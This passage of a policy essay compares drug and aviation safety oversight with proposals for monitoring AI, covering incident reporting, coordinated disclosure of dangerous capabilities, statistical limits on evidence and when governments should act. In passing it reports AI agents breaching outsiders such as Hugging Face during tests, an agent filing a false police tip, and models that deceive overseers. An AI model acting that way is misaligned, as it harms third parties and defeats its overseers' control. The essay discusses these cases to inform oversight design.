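Aviation divides the work differently, separating only the investigation of failures from approval and routine monitoring. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and monitors their safety, belongs to the Department of Transportation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was once attached to the same department. In 1974 Congress made it fully independent so that it could criticise the FAA without answering to the department. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes,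 but it cannot ground an aircraft. Courts may not admit its reports as evidence in claims for damages, a protection similar to the narrower kind of safe harbour for AI incident reports. The separation did not make the FAA quick to doubt its own approvals. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it grounded the aircraft later than most foreign regulators did.

These cases support independent judgement more strongly than separate data. Graham needed access to prescriptions and hospital records, as a new agency would have. He lacked the freedom to publish and a way to make someone with authority respond. A regulator can give its safety staff both without moving them to a separate agency, though they will be safer from pressure if their budget and promotions do not depend on the people they criticise. An outside investigator is most useful when the regulator's own decisions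 may have contributed to the harm.

### Does the comparison work for AI?

Several writers on AI borrow from these fields. Gailmard and colleagues cite proposals for "FDA-style" approval, including work by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, and base their own design on reporting systems in medicine and transport. Küsters and CSET draw on accident investigation. Stanford HAI argues that governments can build adverse event reporting gradually, without massive new spending or new agencies.

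Reporting is the cheapest part of the drug system to copy, but it helped least with Vioxx. It should work well for unusual events, such as an AI agent filing a false police tip. Depression and dependence are common with or without chatbots, so governments would need something closer to Sentinel to monitor them. Four differences between drugs and AI make such a system harder to build.

**AI models change after release.** Vioxx was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so every year on sale added to the evidence about it. A developer may replace or retune a chatbot every few months, much sooner than the two years of records that Moslemzadeh and colleagues needed. Records of harm would have to include the exact version, and regulators would have to work out which findings still apply to the next version. However, a developer can switch off a model for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did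 in June 2026, while a patient may keep recalled pills at home for years.

**One model has many uses.** The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for a particular illness, and a doctor decides whether it suits a particular patient. The same chatbot may write code for one person and discuss suicide with another, with no professional deciding whether it suits either of them. A single judgment that the chatbot's benefits outweigh its risks would therefore mean very little. A regulator could judge particular uses instead, much as the EU does for high-risk applications, but people also use general chatbots in ways no one has assessed.

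**No patient record links AI use to harm.** Kaiser could connect a prescription to a later heart attack because it held records of both. No common identifier connects OpenAI's conversations to hospitals' diagnoses. Linking them would expose some of people's most private data, although Sentinel's method of running queries where the data are held and collecting only totals would reduce the risk. Researchers would also need a fair comparison, because some heavy users would have become ill anyway. They could compare users who received an update early with similar users who received it later. Developers could fairly easily arrange this.

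**Drugs also harm people before approval, but regulation starts early enough to cover this.** A company must submit its plans and its laboratory and animal results to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people. During trials, it has 15 days to report any serious, unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The equivalent for AI would be notifying a regulator before running dangerous tests on an unreleased model and quickly reporting anything that goes wrong.

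Trial volunteers have also agreed to take part, and doctors monitor them. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and OpenAI did not know that the test had reached the company. The tester can also be a public body, as when agents in AISI's own test acted against outsiders. The FDA is a poor model for that situation because it does not normally run the trials it reviews. Aviation is a better model because its investigator answers to neither the tester nor the department above the tester.

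## How monitoring reaches a decision

David Graham had evidence that Vioxx was dangerous, but he could not get anyone with authority to act on it. AI monitoring can fail in the same way, because a test result or an incident report protects people only if it reaches someone who can use it. People who record harm can use test results to decide what to look for. Testers can use incidents to find out what they missed and whether their scores predict harm. A government can also act on either kind of evidence, because it crosses a threshold set in advance or because a minister judges that action is needed.

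### From a test result to the people watching for harm

Testers often ask whether someone could misuse a model. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter post *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the answer is always yes. They would rather use tests to give defenders early warning of what attackers can newly do, such as automating a whole attack, from studying a victim's social media to hiding the traces. Most of the defences will be outside the model. For example, an email scanner can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

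Investigators can use the same finding to decide what to record. If tests show that a model can carry out a whole break-in, investigators of real break-ins should start recording how quickly the intruder moved from one step to the next. If a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, a form for reporting harm should include the length of the conversation.

These findings are most useful before release. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that data on how much people used a system and how it failed may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start.

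### How a warning could travel through government

A warning about a dangerous ability also has to reach defenders outside the company, preferably before criminals hear of it. Coordinated disclosure is one design for this, adapted from the way security researchers report software flaws. Whoever finds the ability tells a central office, the coordinator, which passes the warning to the people best placed to respond. In the United States, a cyber warning might travel like this:

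1. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. It tells the coordinator.
2. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and sends it to CISA.
3. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president. The developer meanwhile strengthens its protection against theft of the model.
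4. Agencies responsible for sectors such as power and water work with the developer, using the model to find flaws in their own systems so that operators can fix them.
5. A year later, an adversary builds a model with similar abilities, but its attacks achieve little.

The plan works only if attackers do not know about the ability or cannot get a model that has it. Expecting operators to have a year to fix their systems is optimistic. AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so operators might have only half a year.

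Even so, an earlier warning would help. Britain's NCSC published its advice on the newest models two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. With coordinated disclosure, network operators could have received it before the release. But a private warning reaches only the defenders on the coordinator's list, which is unlikely to include every volunteer who maintains open-source software.

Some warnings have no obvious recipient. A cyber threat can go to CISA and a biological one to the health department, but no US agency is clearly responsible for handling a model that deceives its overseers. Reporting can also be legally risky. An evaluator who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them, so the coordinator would need a way to protect people who report in good faith.

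The same system could also carry evidence of harm. The legal scholar Noam Kolt and colleagues propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers report dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses together. Other developers could see the safety information if they contributed their own, but only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. An official who received reports of both capabilities and incidents could notice that a capability found in one company's tests had just appeared in another company's incident.

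### From an incident back to the tests

A single incident report rarely explains what went wrong or how many other people are at risk. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose combining it with two other types of data:

| Type of information | Examples | Who usually has it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
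| Model integration and use | Total use, and use by industry or region | Companies that host models | Competitors could learn where the market has gaps |
| Application use | What people ask for, which tools the AI can operate, anonymised chat logs | Companies that build applications | Privacy, and people who agree to share logs may be unusual |
| Incidents and impacts | Reported harm, surveys of the people affected, employment figures | Often outside observers | Defining an incident and proving its cause |

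Stein and colleagues use "interconnected" monitoring to mean linking these types of data to one another and to particular remedies. Suppose job applicants complain that several employers rejected them because of their names. Integration data might show that all the employers bought software built on the same model, and application data might show that the software used the model to screen CVs. Officials would then know that one fault could affect applicants across an industry, and that correcting the model might help more people than taking action against each employer.

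Governments already collect similar data about other industries. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. It could request figures on AI use in much the same way. But nobody holds complete figures for open models, because people can run them on their own machines.

Testers can use this evidence to write better tests. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* argues that findings from real use should shape what developers evaluate in the next version. Anthropic did this when it recreated one of its models' intrusions as a simulation to test newer models. A developer might, however, train its next model to behave well in that one scenario without correcting the wider fault. Testers can guard against this by keeping some reconstructions secret.

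Records of harm can also show whether a test measures the right thing. Suppose three chatbots score 90%, 95% and 99% on a test of how they respond to people in crisis. If the chatbots with higher scores have lower rates of serious harm per million users, the test is probably useful. If the rates are unrelated to the scores, testers may need a different test.

The comparison can easily mislead, because a developer may put its strictest safeguards on the model with the most worrying scores, and that model could then have the best safety record. Testers should therefore compare models with similar safeguards and users. They should also repeat the comparison, since *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that performance can get worse as real conditions diverge from those the developer trained the model for.

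### What it means when nobody reports a harm

A company may say that people have used its model a million times without any reports of a particular serious harm. How reassuring that is depends on what share of such harms people report.

Let *p* be the chance that one use causes the harm, *r* the chance that someone reports a harm that occurs, and *n* the number of uses. Each use produces a report with probability *pr*, so the chance of no reports is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *npr* is about 3. If *p* were higher than 3/(*nr*), the chance of no reports would be below 5%. So when no reports arrive, 3/(*nr*) is the 95% upper bound on *p*.

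If a system is used a million times and one in ten harms is reported, the bound on the rate of harm is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion uses would cause 30,000 harms. One in ten may be too high, since by one estimate doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions.

The calculation assumes that uses are independent and that past uses are representative of future ones. Neither is quite true of chatbots. If the million uses came from 10,000 people who each used the chatbot 100 times, and the harm depends mainly on who the user is, there are effectively only 10,000 independent cases, and the bound weakens to 3 in 10,000 people. An update or a new group of users, such as children, can also make the earlier record irrelevant.

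Better reporting strengthens the evidence as much as more use does. If people reported half of all harms instead of a tenth, the same million uses would give a bound one-fifth as high. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports directly from the people affected and analysing them together, to supplement existing incident databases.

For common harms, this kind of evidence accumulates quickly. If one harm in ten is reported, 30,000 uses without a report rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A popular chatbot could reach that number within minutes. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes 30 million uses without a report.

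But in both cases, about 30 people could have suffered the harm by then without anyone reporting it. That number is 3/*r*, however many uses there have been. A regulator might accept 30 cases of mild harm while learning that a product is fairly safe, but it could not accept 30 catastrophes, or even the three that the formula still allows when people report every harm.

A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 45% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of going five years without one. Evidence about rare catastrophes has to come mostly from upstream monitoring, which can show, before anyone tries the dangerous steps, that a model can perform them.

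But tests cannot supply the missing probability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of past cases nor a set of rules to calculate from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

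### Fixed thresholds and ministers' judgement

A government can decide in advance what result will make it act. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends similar triggers that would stop an AI system when it exceeds a set level of risk. A government could also set the highest share of chatbot users in crisis that it will tolerate, and act when the share rises above it.

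Fixed thresholds save time in an emergency and make it harder for a company to argue its way out of a bad result. They also give companies a reason to stay just below the limit, perhaps by testing less thoroughly. A threshold has little effect unless crossing it leads to a definite consequence. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards despite its "Critical" rating for hacking.

Ministers can consider evidence that nobody anticipated, but their decisions depend on who reaches them and how. In June 2026 a company's tip seems to have prompted the US restrictions on Anthropic's models, while AISI's letter on losing control of AI reached the British prime minister through official channels.

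The Future Society's report found few established links between safety institutes, which have much of the technical expertise, and regulators, which have enforcement powers. It also described the unsettled question of whether a company's disclosure should automatically trigger consequences or only add to the evidence.

A reasonable middle course would be a threshold that requires a decision without dictating it. If a test result or a rate of harm crossed the threshold, the responsible minister would have to choose a response within, say, 14 days and publish the reasons, even if the decision was to do nothing.

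### Acting on demonstrated capability

Someone still has to choose which evidence should lead to action. One view is that governments should act once tests show a dangerous ability, without waiting for injuries. The best argument for this concerns extreme events. Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), argues that policymakers tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. AI companies have little incentive to correct this because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Abilities can also appear suddenly. In one experiment, a model went from complete failure on logic and maths questions to near-perfect answers just from longer training.

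Kolt recommends giving extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing policies. He draws on the maximin principle, under which regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the worst plausible result of releasing a model immediately is 10,000 deaths, while the worst result of a two-month delay is 100 deaths because patients wait longer for a useful medical tool. Regulators following maximin would choose the delay, however unlikely either outcome is.

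Maximin is usually a poor guide, because it ignores likelihood and ordinary benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies, defends it only for some situations where nobody can assign probabilities. Kolt also rejects a stricter precautionary principle, partly because failing to use a technology can be dangerous too. Tests help limit which imagined disasters count, because they can show whether a model has the abilities a disaster would require.

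The strongest objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that it is hard to judge a model's potential for harm from its abilities without knowing how people will use it. A phishing email may look like any other work email, with the danger on the web page it links to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. Safety engineers in other industries also consider how a system will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that these engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, whereas work on frontier AI usually considers dangers that are not specific to one application.

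Restrictions may not stay effective for long. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competitors can match leading models within months, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep a capability scarce. They prefer investing in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They cite the software industry, which coped with automated tools that found flaws far faster than people could, partly because defenders used the same tools.

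They are especially wary of measures that respond to harm nobody has yet observed, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. The US order against Anthropic arguably did all three a few weeks later.

The argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made in their 2024 post applies less well to the breaches of 2026. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the problem was the models' behaviour and the test environment, not a malicious user. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also expected companies to discover badly behaved systems in low-stakes settings before trusting them with anything important, but OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. As *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues in reply, some safety measures belong in the model and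 others in the system around it.

### Acting on observed harm

The opposite view is that governments should begin with people who have been hurt and work back to the cause. Another essay from the Knight Institute criticises "if-then" rules, which prescribe a safeguard if a model shows a particular ability. Such rules start with a possible danger in the model and look for ways it might hurt someone, and reducing that danger may not reduce the harm.

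The essay compares this with Hurricane Katrina. After a broken levee flooded New Orleans, the government built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a filter that blocks a chatbot's worst answers may do little for a lonely person who talks to it all night.

Evidence of harm also gives a government a better justification for restricting people's freedom. A well-documented pattern of injuries would be harder for critics to reject than a forecast of disaster, whose assumptions they may not share. The government can then fit the remedy to the harm that occurred.

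One objection to waiting for evidence of harm is that people have to suffer before the government learns anything. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or too fast for anyone to respond. They also argue that waiting first harms the victims, who then have to seek compensation through slow and expensive legal processes. People with small losses may never sue, even if their combined losses are enormous. The calculation above makes the objection stronger for catastrophes, because years without one would be almost no evidence of safety.

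Few careful writers recommend waiting for harm before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and help schools and hospitals strengthen their computer systems now. They disagree with Kolt largely about whom to regulate before harm occurs.

### Acting on either, with different remedies

Governments can also respond differently to evidence of risk and evidence of harm. A worrying test result might lead to a private warning, extra monitoring or early access for defenders. Proof of harm could justify a recall, a fine or compensation. Curl and Rozenshtein expect an effective system to need some combination of prevention and response.

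The best argument for this approach is that it matches the cost of a mistake to the strength of the evidence. Suppose an attack would cause £10 billion of damage. A warning system that costs £10 million is worth having if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the attack. A ban that costs £5 billion needs a chance of more than 50%. Officials only need to know whether the probability is above the break-even point. That partly answers the complaint that estimates of AI risk have no firm basis, though estimates that differ by orders of magnitude may still fall on both sides of that point.

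This approach is weakest when a mild response would not work. If tests showed that a model could help a novice start a pandemic, a warning to hospitals would not be enough. The government would have to consider blocking the release on evidence of capability alone, before any case occurred. Officials might hesitate too long if they were used to mild responses, or act too readily if they had kept an undefined emergency power.

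Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of strong intervention to say where they would stop, which is fair in this case. A legislature could specify in advance which test results would justify blocking a model, who must reproduce them, and how soon the restriction would expire unless new evidence supported it.
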